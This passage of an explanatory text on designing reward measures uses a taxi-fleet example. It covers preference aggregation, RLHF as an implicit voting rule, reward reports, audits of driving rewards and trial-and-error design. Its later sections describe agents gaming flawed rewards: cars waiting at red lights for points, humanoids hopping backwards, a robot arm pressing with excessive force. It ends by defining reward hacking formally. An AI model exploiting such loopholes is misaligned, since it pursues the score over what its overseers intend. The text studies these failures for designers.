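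Rawls did not conclude that neither side is correct. On the opposing view, there is a right penalty for the health service, and at least one of the designers is wrong without knowing it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin warned against confusing uncertainty with the absence of a right answer. If two people can't tell which of them is right, it takes a separate argument to show that neither is. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a legitimate disagreement as proof that both sides are correct, because the three conditions show only that nobody has found a mistake.

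Dworkin's distinction also provides a reply to Chang. A designer who isn't sure which assistant is better would also hesitate after a tiny improvement to either one, even if one of them had been better all along. Chang answers that some cases involve no such ignorance. Someone who has just tasted coffee and tea may find neither better, and may still think so when the coffee is slightly more fragrant, although they know everything relevant about how the drinks taste to them. This answer is more convincing for drinks than for medical advice, because people are good judges of their own enjoyment, while a designer can easily be mistaken about how much an injury matters to a patient.

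The dispute affects what the designers should do after they choose. If one of them may be mistaken, they have a reason to keep looking for arguments, talk to patients, and make the penalty easy to change. If the two versions are on a par, they can commit to one without expecting to discover that the other was better.

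## Settling on a measure for several people

Two designers may have good reasons for choosing different weights, but a taxi fleet needs one rule for each trip. Someone has to decide whose views count and how to combine them.

A driving measure affects many people who had no part in writing it. Passengers gain from faster trips and bear some of the risk of a crash. Pedestrians and cyclists also bear risk but save no time. Other drivers get stuck behind overly cautious taxis. The manufacturer and the fleet's owner earn money from trips and lose it in crashes, and regulators answer to the public for both traffic and injuries. These groups would probably give injuries different weights, so including another group can change the result as much as changing the rule can.

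### Averages, medians and votes

Suppose three designers price a serious injury at $1 million, $5 million and $15 million. As before, policy C is best below about $1.67 million, A above about $13.3 million and B in between, so each designer has a different favourite. They could use the mean of their prices, use the median, or vote on two policies at a time:

| Rule | Third designer says $15 million | Third designer says $100 million |
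|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $7 million, so B | $35.3 million, so A |
| Median price | $5 million, so B | $5 million, so B |
| Pairwise majority vote | B | B |

B wins the vote because the first two designers prefer it to A and the last two prefer it to C.

The third designer wants A. Under the mean, she can get it by claiming any price above $34 million, whatever she really thinks. The first designer can't prevent this by lowering his price. Even if he drops it to zero, she only has to raise hers above $35 million, and her claim has no upper limit.

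Under the median, she has no reason to exaggerate. Any claim above $5 million leaves the median where it is, and a lower claim could only move the fleet further from A. Misreporting doesn't help her under voting either, as long as each designer's votes have to fit some price. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

The median and the vote agree because the policies form a line from safest to fastest, and each designer likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that under these conditions the middle designer's favourite wins every pairwise vote.

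The median gives a sincere price of $100 million no more influence than a bluff. It can also be less moderate than the mean. If two representatives of pedestrians join the original three designers and each prices an injury at $20 million, the median rises to $15 million and the fleet switches to A. The mean rises only to $12.2 million, so using it would keep the fleet on B.

The fleet could also draw one designer's name at random and use that designer's price. No designer would gain by lying, because a false price matters only if the designer who gave it is drawn. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule of this kind, called a random dictatorship, is strategyproof for AI systems whose users' utilities are weighted sums of known features. But with the original three designers, the draw would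 give the fleet an average of 26.7 minutes and 3 injuries, and B is better on both.

When the designers must choose several weights, the policies may no longer form a line, and the designers' votes can form a cycle, as the rankings by speed, safety and comfort did. By Arrow's theorem, no remedy that uses only rankings is perfect. In an MIT lecture, the engineer Richard de Neufville concludes that a group has no unique value function to maximise, although its members can still agree on a procedure.

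Taking the median of each weight separately avoids cycles but can produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose one designer cares about noise, another about jolts and the third about waiting. Each would pay $10 to fix their own problem and nothing to fix the others. A software update fixes all three for $6, so every designer thinks it is worth buying. But two of the three designers put a price of zero on each problem, so all three median prices are zero. Under the combined measure, the update is worth nothing and should be rejected. The mean prices are $3.33 each, which add up to $10, so the update is worth buying under a measure based on means.

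### Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities

The economist John Harsanyi gave a more general argument for adding in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the three assumptions behind his aggregation theorem:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The overall ranking meets them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

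Harsanyi showed that the overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of people's utilities,

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

with a positive weight for each person. To see why, suppose two options give each person the same utility. Everyone is indifferent, so the options must tie overall. This means that the overall value depends only on people's utilities. Tossing a coin between two options averages each person's utility, and by the second assumption it averages the overall value too. A function that averages in this way for every mixture is a weighted sum, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

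The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and even "equal weights" can mean different things. One example is the designers whose prices are $1 million, $5 million and $100 million. If each designer's utility is minus the dollar cost of time and injuries, adding the utilities is equivalent to using the mean price of $35.3 million, and the fleet chooses A. Dividing each designer's utility by that designer's price leaves their preferences unchanged but expresses the costs in injuries instead of dollars. Adding these utilities is equivalent to using a price of about $2.5 million, and the fleet chooses B. The first designer would then gain by understating his price, since claiming $500,000 would make the fleet choose C.

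The designers' choices can't show which scale is right, because they reveal how each designer trades time against injuries but not whether an hour matters more to one designer than to another. Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that a utility function based on choices between lotteries may not measure how well someone's life is going. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory provided one, so Harsanyi was free to propose his. Even if Greaves is right, Harsanyi's proposal gives each person a separate scale, and the fleet's designers still need a way to compare those scales.

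A second objection concerns fairness. Suppose the fleet has to test risky software in one of two similar neighbourhoods. Tossing a coin gives the same total utility as choosing the northern one, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. Anyone who ranks the toss above choosing either neighbourhood outright violates the independence condition, and so rejects Harsanyi's second assumption. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, credit the economist Peter Diamond with extending egalitarian objections to risky choices like this one. A designer could reply by making fair treatment one of the attributes, but would then have to decide how much weight to give it.

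Mongin and Pivato put more emphasis on a third problem, which is that the theorem assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose new software will make the taxis either faster or safer. The fleet's owner gains 10 points if they are faster and loses 10 if they are safer, and the reverse is true for a pedestrians' group. The owner is 90% sure they will be faster and the group is 90% sure they will be safer, so each expects to gain 8 points and wants the software. But their gains add up to zero in either case, so an agent that used a single probability and weighted them equally would reject the software if installing it cost anything. Rejecting it seems right, since the two agree only because at least one of them is badly mistaken.

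*Servant of Many Masters* (2017), however, shows that when people with different beliefs share an agent, one that uses a fixed weighted sum can be worse, by each person's own estimate, than one whose priorities shift over time towards whoever predicted its observations better. The owner and the pedestrians would both accept this arrangement, because each expects to predict better. That might suit two companies that have signed a contract, but it would be hard to explain to an injured pedestrian that her safety counted for less because her representatives had made a bad forecast.

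### The voting rule inside pooled feedback

Developers of language models already combine many people's preferences, often without choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and developers train the language model to earn high scores. Developers usually pool the comparisons without distinguishing one person from another.

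In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the training data, such as who made the comparison. They prove that when there is hidden context, the standard method ranks options by their Borda count, assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can give each option any score. An option's Borda count is the proportion of comparisons it would win against randomly chosen alternatives. Ranking options this way gives the same order as awarding points for first, second and third place.

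Suppose five people compare the taxi policies. Three price an injury at $15 million and rank the policies A, B, C. The other two price it at $3 million and rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B comes first, although most of the group prefers A to either alternative. B may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But it wins only because C is on the list, and without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%.

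People can also manipulate the count. If two of A's three supporters falsely say that they prefer C to B, B's count falls to 50% and A wins. No price per injury fits their false ranking of A, C, B, but people who only compare pairs never have to name a price.

A small change in how developers prepare the data can also change the winner. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Training then ranks options by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), and A comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences amounts to some voting rule.

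The list of options is a particular problem for language models because they tend to produce many near-copies of an answer. Adding copies can change the scores of other answers, as adding C did here. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers in large groups of similar ones, though someone has to decide which answers are similar enough to group. They also note that a simple reward model, which has to score all answers with the same few parameters, can rank one answer above another even when everybody prefers the second.

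Pooling also loses information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point each from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 points. On average, users gain 3.2 points, but four in five prefer answers without the information, so training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average utilities from comparisons alone.

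Their own method learns a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one, so it can show where people or criteria disagree. They tested it on data in which some people had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. On prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards, an ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. A version of the new method that judged each answer by the low end of its range did so 13.4% of the time. It was slightly less accurate at recognising helpful answers, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

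*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examines how much average utility such methods can lose, and finds that an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible worst case. Nash learning looks for a policy, which may choose among answers at random, that does at least as well as any other in head-to-head comparisons. According to Halpern and colleagues, when people almost always choose the answer they like better, the worst-case loss from standard reward learning is at least about twice as large as that from Nash learning. Reliable choices make the problem worse because people then choose the same way whether they care a little or a lot. Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can help, because with only one from each person, an indifferent group can look the same as a bitterly divided one.

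*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who give false feedback to influence the result. It shows that in the worst case, one such person can ruin a policy trained by an existing method. But with *k* people, any fully strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average utility, because it must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. The paper proposes a method that estimates each person's weights and takes the median of each weight, with an allowance for uncertainty. This method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, provided that the available policies can vary each feature independently of the others. A taxi, for example, would need to be able to make trips faster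 without affecting safety, which is often impossible.

### Letting people choose for themselves

A designer can avoid some of these problems by letting each passenger set some of the weights instead of imposing one measure on everyone. Compared with B, policy C saves two minutes a trip and causes four more serious injuries in 10 million trips, or one in 2.5 million. At $5 million per injury, the extra risk costs $2 a trip, so C is worth choosing only if the passenger values an hour at more than $60. A passenger in a hurry might well choose C, but the person injured could be a pedestrian. It therefore makes sense to let passengers set the weights on their own time and comfort, while the fleet fixes the price of an injury and caps the value a passenger can place on an hour.

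Another approach is to offer a short menu of policies, none of which dominates another. Tesla does something like this with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. According to *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, owners could once set a maximum speed. Tesla replaced this setting with five profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which control the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes. In August 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, indicated that the old setting would not return.

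Many owners want to choose their speed separately from their driving style. Because the profiles combine the two, someone who likes to drive briskly but rarely change lanes may find none that suits them. The profiles also change with software updates. Some owners complain that "Standard" is too fast, while others find that "Mad Max" sometimes drives below the speed limit.

The owner of a Tesla chooses a driving profile, but Tesla decides how the car drives under it, and the driver is responsible for the result. In August 2026, police stopped a Tesla travelling at 64 miles per hour in a 45 zone, and the driver blamed Full Self-Driving. The police replied that he was still legally responsible, as SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* reports.

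A menu also gives people outside the car, such as cyclists, no say in how it drives. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes tests around Brussels by a Belgian road-safety group, in which FSD broke the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists illegally.

Regulators can protect them by setting minimum standards that every profile must meet. If a regulator allowed at most two serious injuries per 10 million trips, the fleet could offer its passengers A and B but not C. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to train an AI system under similar limits, by maximising people's total utility while capping the harm to any person or group.

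Minimum standards must be enforced as well as written into the rules. Speed limits already exist, but Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, was reviewing a petition in October about Tesla's fleet of about 1,000 driverless taxis. NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software handles sun glare, fog and dust. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that this investigation has reached the engineering analysis stage, which means the agency has found enough evidence to suggest a real safety problem. Drivers may reasonably prefer faster or slower cars, but nobody would choose one that performs poorly in fog.

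Chatbots leave more room for personal choice, because an answer mainly affects the person who reads it. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that show several answers at once, select a policy to match a user's stated preferences, or learn each user's weights from a few comparisons. They note that such systems may narrow what people read and reinforce their views, so some researchers want limits here too.

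### Recording the choice

Whichever rule a fleet uses, people can challenge the result only if they know what it is and how the fleet arrived at it. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that records what a system optimises and why, and that its designers keep updating after the system is in use. It has six sections, which a taxi fleet might fill in like this:

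| Section | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the fleet, when this measure took effect, whom to contact |
| Optimization intent | Reduce time and injuries, at $20 an hour and $5 million per injury; also monitor injuries by neighbourhood, though they are not in the reward |
| Institutional interface | Passengers, pedestrians and other groups with a stake, and how they can contest a decision |
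| Implementation | How the fleet counts injuries, and how three designers settled on the price |
| Evaluation | Results from simulated and real trips, and the safety standards that apply |
| System maintenance | A review every six months, events that would trigger an earlier one, and a log of changes |

The log is the main difference from documents that describe a model only at its release. A similar log for FSD would show an owner what "Standard" meant before and after an update.

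The institutional interface section covers whether and how users and other stakeholders can contest the system's decisions. Under system maintenance, one suggested trigger for an early review is a request from a named stakeholder group with the power to demand an audit. For the taxi fleet, that could be a residents' association. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a companion paper for policymakers, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) say that outside auditors should be able to check the design choices and that people should be able to challenge those choices in court. They expect the main readers to be trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society organisations.

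A Reward Report doesn't by itself give anyone these powers. A company could answer "no" to the question about contesting decisions and still have filled in the form honestly. The residents' association would need a law, a licence condition or a contract to make the fleet act on its audit.

The report would also be more useful if it included the rejected prices. If it gave only the final figure of $5 million, the residents could object that the figure was too low, but they would not know that one of the fleet's own designers had argued for $15 million.

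## Checking a measure before relying on it

A measure can contain mistakes even when the fleet operator publishes it with the reasons for every weight. Some mistakes have nothing to do with values. A designer who prices a serious injury at $1 million and one who prices it at $15 million would both reject a measure that scored a crash above staying parked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for finding such mistakes. The checks are meant for reward functions, but most of them work for any score of a whole run.

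| Check | What to ask | A failure is |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Are there points for a way of behaving, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged? | an error |
| Preference order | Does a run ever score above one that people agree is better? | an error |
| Indifference point | How much risk makes acting and doing nothing score the same, and is it more than people would accept? | an error |
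| Loopholes | Do trained agents behave badly in ways that earn points? | an error |
| Missing attributes | Does the score leave out something people want? | a warning |
| Redundant attributes | Does the score count anything twice? | a warning |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward until one particular agent did well? | a warning |
| Incomplete description | Is the full reward written down, with the discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end a run? | a warning |

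The last check matters because a penalty of 0.1 points per step subtracts 1 point a second if steps last 100 milliseconds, but half a point if they last 200. Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten gave all these details, so Knox's team had to write to the researchers behind the other nine.

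Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers. Some rewards gave points for overtaking, and others deducted points for changing lanes or straying from the middle of the lane. These encourage reasonable habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Of the ten papers they studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the outcomes the designers wanted or offered any guarantee that it was safe. Shaping can be hard to distinguish from desired outcomes. For example, one reward favoured the right-hand lane, which is the law in some US states and only a habit elsewhere.

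### Comparing two runs

A designer can check a measure's preference order by scoring two runs that everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and the crash scored higher under seven of those nine.

The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, included a reward that gave a car one point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points if a collision damaged it as badly as the damage scale allowed. On a one-kilometre route, a car that was wrecked halfway would score about 500 points, and a parked car would score 0. A designer can calculate these scores without training an agent.

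The taxi fleet's measure fails a similar comparison in the opposite direction. Under policy B, a trip costs $8.67 in passengers' time and, at $5 million per injury, $1 in expected injuries. A taxi that never leaves the garage costs nothing, so it scores better than any taxi that carries a passenger. This didn't affect the comparison of policies A, B and C, because all three make the same 10 million trips. But an agent that could refuse trips would refuse them all, unless the measure credited each completed trip with more than $9.67.

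The fleet might instead give credit for the share of the route a taxi covers. Knox and colleagues found a problem with this measure. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another cancels half its trips in advance and completes the rest. Both cover half the route on average, so they get equal credit, but the researchers would much rather commute with the second.

A single comparison can show that a measure is wrong, but not how wrong. When people have time to rank many pairs of trajectories, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient gives a better idea of this by counting how often the measure agrees with their rankings.

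### How much risk makes driving worthwhile

A measure can rank arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing, and still encourage reckless driving. A car usually has to choose between staying parked and taking a trip that will probably go well but could end in a crash. The designer therefore also needs to know what probability of a crash would make the measure rate the two options equally.

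Let *S* be the score for a successful trip, *I* the score for staying idle and *C* the score for crashing halfway. If a trip succeeds with probability *p*, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when

*p* · *S* + (1 − *p*) · *C* = *I*.

Rearranging this gives the number of successful trips per crash at the indifference point:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*I* − *C*)/(*S* − *I*).

Suppose a successful trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −1,000. Ten successful trips then offset one crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long, the car covers 100 kilometres on those ten trips and another 5 on the trip that ends in the crash, so driving and staying parked score the same at one crash per 105 kilometres. Any car that crashes less often than that scores better by driving than by staying parked.

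Few people would get into a car that crashes once for every ten successful trips. To move the indifference point to one crash per million kilometres, the designer needs 99,999.5 successful trips per crash, and therefore a penalty of 9,999,950 points. A penalty of 1,000 points is too small by a factor of about 10,000, even though it is ten times the reward of 100.

The indifference point also depends on the length of the trip. With the original scores and trips of 1 kilometre, it is one crash per 10.5 kilometres. A designer who wants the same standard of safety per kilometre on all trips can't give every trip the same reward and every crash the same penalty.

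Two of the nine reward functions had ranked the parked car above the crash, but both failed this check. In one of them, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, a car earned 1 point for crossing an intersection, lost 10 for a collision, and lost 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passed. A car that waited until its 20 seconds ran out scored −1. If a successful crossing takes five seconds, it scores 0.75, and crossing has the same average score as waiting when the car makes about five successful crossings per crash. The time deduction makes the car more willing to take risks because it loses points by waiting.

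Knox and colleagues compared the indifference points with the crash rate of a hypothetical drunk teenage driver. They took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much more often people crash when they are over the legal alcohol limit. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would still have been worthwhile for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as this teenager. The estimate for the teenager is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the result. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing game, so it should not be judged by the standards of a public road.

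People can use the check without agreeing on exactly how much risk is acceptable. One designer might accept one crash per million kilometres and another only one per 5 million, but both would reject a measure that allowed one per kilometre.

Some designers object that a very large penalty spoils training. A beginner crashes constantly, so an agent that loses 10 million points for each crash may correctly learn never to move, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a better driver, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The difficulty justifies training with a different reward for a while, but not judging the finished car by a lenient one.

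### Driving rewards since the survey

The papers in the survey date from 2017 to 2020. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found many of the same habits. Most designers added up separate terms for safety, progress and comfort, several left comfort out, and a common safety term was a fixed penalty, the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. However, several of the papers reviewed were also in the earlier survey, so the review is weak evidence about newer work. Abouelazm and colleagues found no established way to validate a reward except the eight checks, which they considered hard to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

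Some later designers have removed shaping altogether. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, describe a loophole in an older reward called Roach, which gave a car points for matching a target speed. The target at a red light was zero, so a stationary car collected points until the light changed. Some cars learned to wait through the short green phase for the next red. CaRL instead gives a car up to 100 points for completing its route, reduces them for offences such as speeding, and ends the run after a collision. The points are finite, so waiting earns nothing. With far more training than earlier systems, CaRL's driver scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark, 42 points more than Roach's.

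CaRL still fails the comparison between the crash and the parked car. A car loses only 1 point for a collision, so one that crashes halfway scores about 49, while a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that cars early in training would not learn to stay still. They correctly point out that the best possible score still goes to a car that completes its route without an offence, but that doesn't help a car that can't drive perfectly decide whether a risky trip is worth making.

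Another popular score, used in the NAVSIM benchmark, passes that comparison by ranking a parked car above a crash. NAVSIM tests planned movements over four seconds and gives a car zero if it causes a collision with another road user. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of the car's marks for progress, time to collision and comfort, with weights of 5, 5 and 2. A parked car that gets nothing for progress and full marks for the rest scores 7/12, or 0.58.

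But a perfect run scores only 1, so the indifference point is 0.58/0.42, or 1.4 successful runs per crash. When people average the score over many runs, a crash lowers the total by no more than one lost run, so multiplying by zero does not amount to an absolute ban on collisions. For the indifference point to reach 100,000 successful runs per crash, a parked car would have to score 0.99999. This matters little if researchers use NAVSIM only to compare planners that all have to drive, but developers increasingly use such scores to train planners too.

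In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested NAVSIM's original score on 42 pairs of planned movements. Each pair was almost identical on everything the score counted, but one movement went in the correct direction and the other went an average of 8.8 metres the wrong way. The two groups' average scores differed by about 0.00002. A newer version of the score penalises driving the wrong way. Training on the original score raised one planner's score from 0.86 to 0.91 while its compliance with lane direction fell slightly, but another planner improved on both.

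A measure that seems sound can also give wrong results because of the software that calculates it. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the newer NAVSIM score to evaluate a planner that drove straight ahead and received no information about other road users. With one combination of software versions, the planner scored 79.6 over 12,146 scenes, while a replay of the human drivers scored 74.0.

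Wei and colleagues traced this to an unstable calculation that often sent the simulated cars kilometres off the road. NAVSIM disregards a planner's failure on any test that the human driver also failed. The faulty calculation made the human driver fail almost everywhere, so NAVSIM disregarded almost all of the blind planner's failures. When they bypassed the calculation, the human drivers scored 88.9 and the blind planner 13.3. Comparing a good driver with an obviously bad one revealed a problem that inspecting the formula alone would not have.

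Other researchers look for such faults before training. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes using verification software to search a model of the car for situations where points for progress or comfort could make up for a loss of safety. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designers noticed that their benchmark checked a car's planned position only at three and five seconds, so the path could wander in between. They checked every second during training and left the benchmark unchanged. Driving researchers have become better at finding faults in their scores, though few designers seem to calculate an indifference point yet.

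### Trial and error

For eight of the driving papers, the authors described how they designed the reward, and all had used trial and error. The designer writes a reward, trains an agent, looks at what it does, and changes the reward until the agent does well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

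A designer may end up with a reward that suits one learning method and not the task. Booth and colleagues tested how much the method matters in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true measure is how many of 200 steps it spends without hunger. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and repeated the exercise, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, so a reward that worked well with one discount factor was hardly more likely than any other to work well with the other.

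They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that with at least one standard algorithm, a reward they had tried and abandoned did much better than the one they submitted. One participant's abandoned reward led to about 138,000 steps without hunger over all of training, compared with about 1,000 for the one submitted.

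More seriously, 53% of the 30 submitted rewards failed to encode the task. In at least some layouts, an agent that maximised such a reward perfectly would still not have done what the participant wanted, so better training can't correct the mistake.

Most of these mistakes came from judging each step separately. The participants had to give points to four conditions, and 83% of them at some point ranked the conditions from best to worst and chose numbers to match. One wrote:

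| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

This ranks individual moments sensibly, since it's best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both. But an agent maximises the total, so it also matters how long each condition lasts and what the agent must go through to reach it. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance in the smaller of the two grids. An agent that walks to the food without becoming thirsty earns 0.3 points on each of the nine steps. It then eats for about ten steps at 1 point each before thirst returns, and walks back for nine steps at −1 each. The round trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. The agent also has about a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food.

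An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step, or about 0.17 if it is thirsty one step in ten. It therefore does better by never eating, even though that scores zero on the true measure. If the participant had compared these two runs instead of four moments, the mistake would have been obvious. Only 30% of the participants mentioned how points accumulate over time.

The study covers one artificial task, and seven of the 30 "experts" were advanced undergraduates. Still, the task was much simpler than driving, and the participants knew the true measure exactly. They could have submitted it as their reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% added shaping.

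Knox and colleagues accept some kinds of trial and error. A designer can freely adjust shaping kept separate from the true reward. It is also reasonable to change the true reward if watching an agent reveals a goal the designer had left out. But it is a mistake to redefine success because an agent is having trouble achieving it.

### When language models write the rewards

Language models can now do the trial and error themselves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares eight such systems on 21 simulated robot tasks. In a typical system, a model reads a description of the task and writes eight reward functions as code. The system trains an agent on each, keeps the best, and reports the results to the model, which writes eight more. After five rounds, the system has trained 40 agents.

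The search can produce high scores, but the researchers also watched what the agents did. On two tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of the 67 agents they filmed earned more than 75% of the benchmark's target reward, and human raters judged the movement of all 9 unnatural. Many of the humanoids flailed. A robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

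The agents' strange movement could have been a quirk of how they learned. To test this, the researchers wrote two policies for the humanoid by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the trained agents, so the fault lay in the benchmark's reward. A designer can run this kind of test with little effort before training anything, by writing a policy that ought to fail and checking its score.

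Two raters judged how far the agents had completed their tasks and how natural their movement looked. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, which suggests that people agree more easily on whether an agent completed its task than on whether it moved naturally. But the evidence is thin, because the raters co-wrote the paper and both rated only 24 of the same clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. The approximate 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.64 to 0.92 for completion and 0.08 to 0.81 for naturalness. The raters also gave identical scores more often for naturalness (53% of clips) than for completion (42%).

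On the humanoid tasks, raters gave the lowest possible score for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings, all with high confidence. A designer can therefore use extreme cases to check a measure, even if people disagree about less extreme ones.

Software can run some checks automatically. One of the systems, CARD, stores earlier runs and trains an agent on a new reward only if that reward scores the successful runs above the failed ones. But such a check is only as good as its examples. While developing their own system, the researchers tested whether each new reward scored an expert policy above a random one. The test rejected none of about 600 candidates, and they eventually dropped it. Almost any reward scores an expert above random twitching, but distinguishing a walk from a backward hop is harder.

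*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) offers a way to find harder examples. Its method treats the designer's reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and keeps track of other rewards that fit the same evidence. It then proposes the situation that should do most to narrow them down, which tends to be one where the current reward fails. The designer sees how the agent would behave there and revises the reward. In a simplified driving task, where a car had to merge into the left lane, this improved the reward faster and uncovered more difficult scenes than the alternatives tested. The method depends on having a simulator that can produce the situations that matter.

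### When several measures pass

Suppose the taxi fleet corrects its measure by crediting each completed trip with $20. Under policy B, a successful trip is then worth $11.33 after subtracting the passenger's time. If trips are 10 kilometres long, the indifference point for each designer's price is:

| Price per serious injury | Kilometres per injury at the indifference point | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
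| $1 million | 0.9 million | C |
| $5 million | 4.4 million | B |
| $15 million | 13.2 million | A |

If the designers reject any measure under which a serious injury every 100,000 kilometres is acceptable, all three prices pass. All three also rank a completed trip above a parked taxi, and a parked taxi above one that injures somebody. The fleet still has to choose between A, B and C, and these checks don't help it decide.

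The designers could make the check stricter by requiring at least a million kilometres per injury, which would rule out the price of $1 million. But the designer who proposed that price could reasonably reject the new limit. The limit and the price determine each other, so arguing about the limit would repeat the designers' original argument about the price.

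## What a capable agent does with a flawed measure

A measure can pass every check its designers think of and still contain a mistake that no agent in testing was able to exploit. For example, rewarding a vacuum cleaner for collecting dirt does no harm until the machine can empty its own bag and collect the same dirt again. An agent can also start to exploit a mistake without new equipment, by getting better at finding high-scoring policies.

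This problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In its usual wording, when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. That is a useful warning, but a designer can't predict from it which measures will fail or how badly.

### When a higher score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made part of the law precise. They call a proxy and a true measure hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Writing *J* for a policy's true value and *J*′ for its value on the proxy, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

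*J*′(π) > *J*′(π′) but *J*(π) < *J*(π′).

If there are no such policies, raising the proxy score can never lower the true one, and the pair is unhackable.

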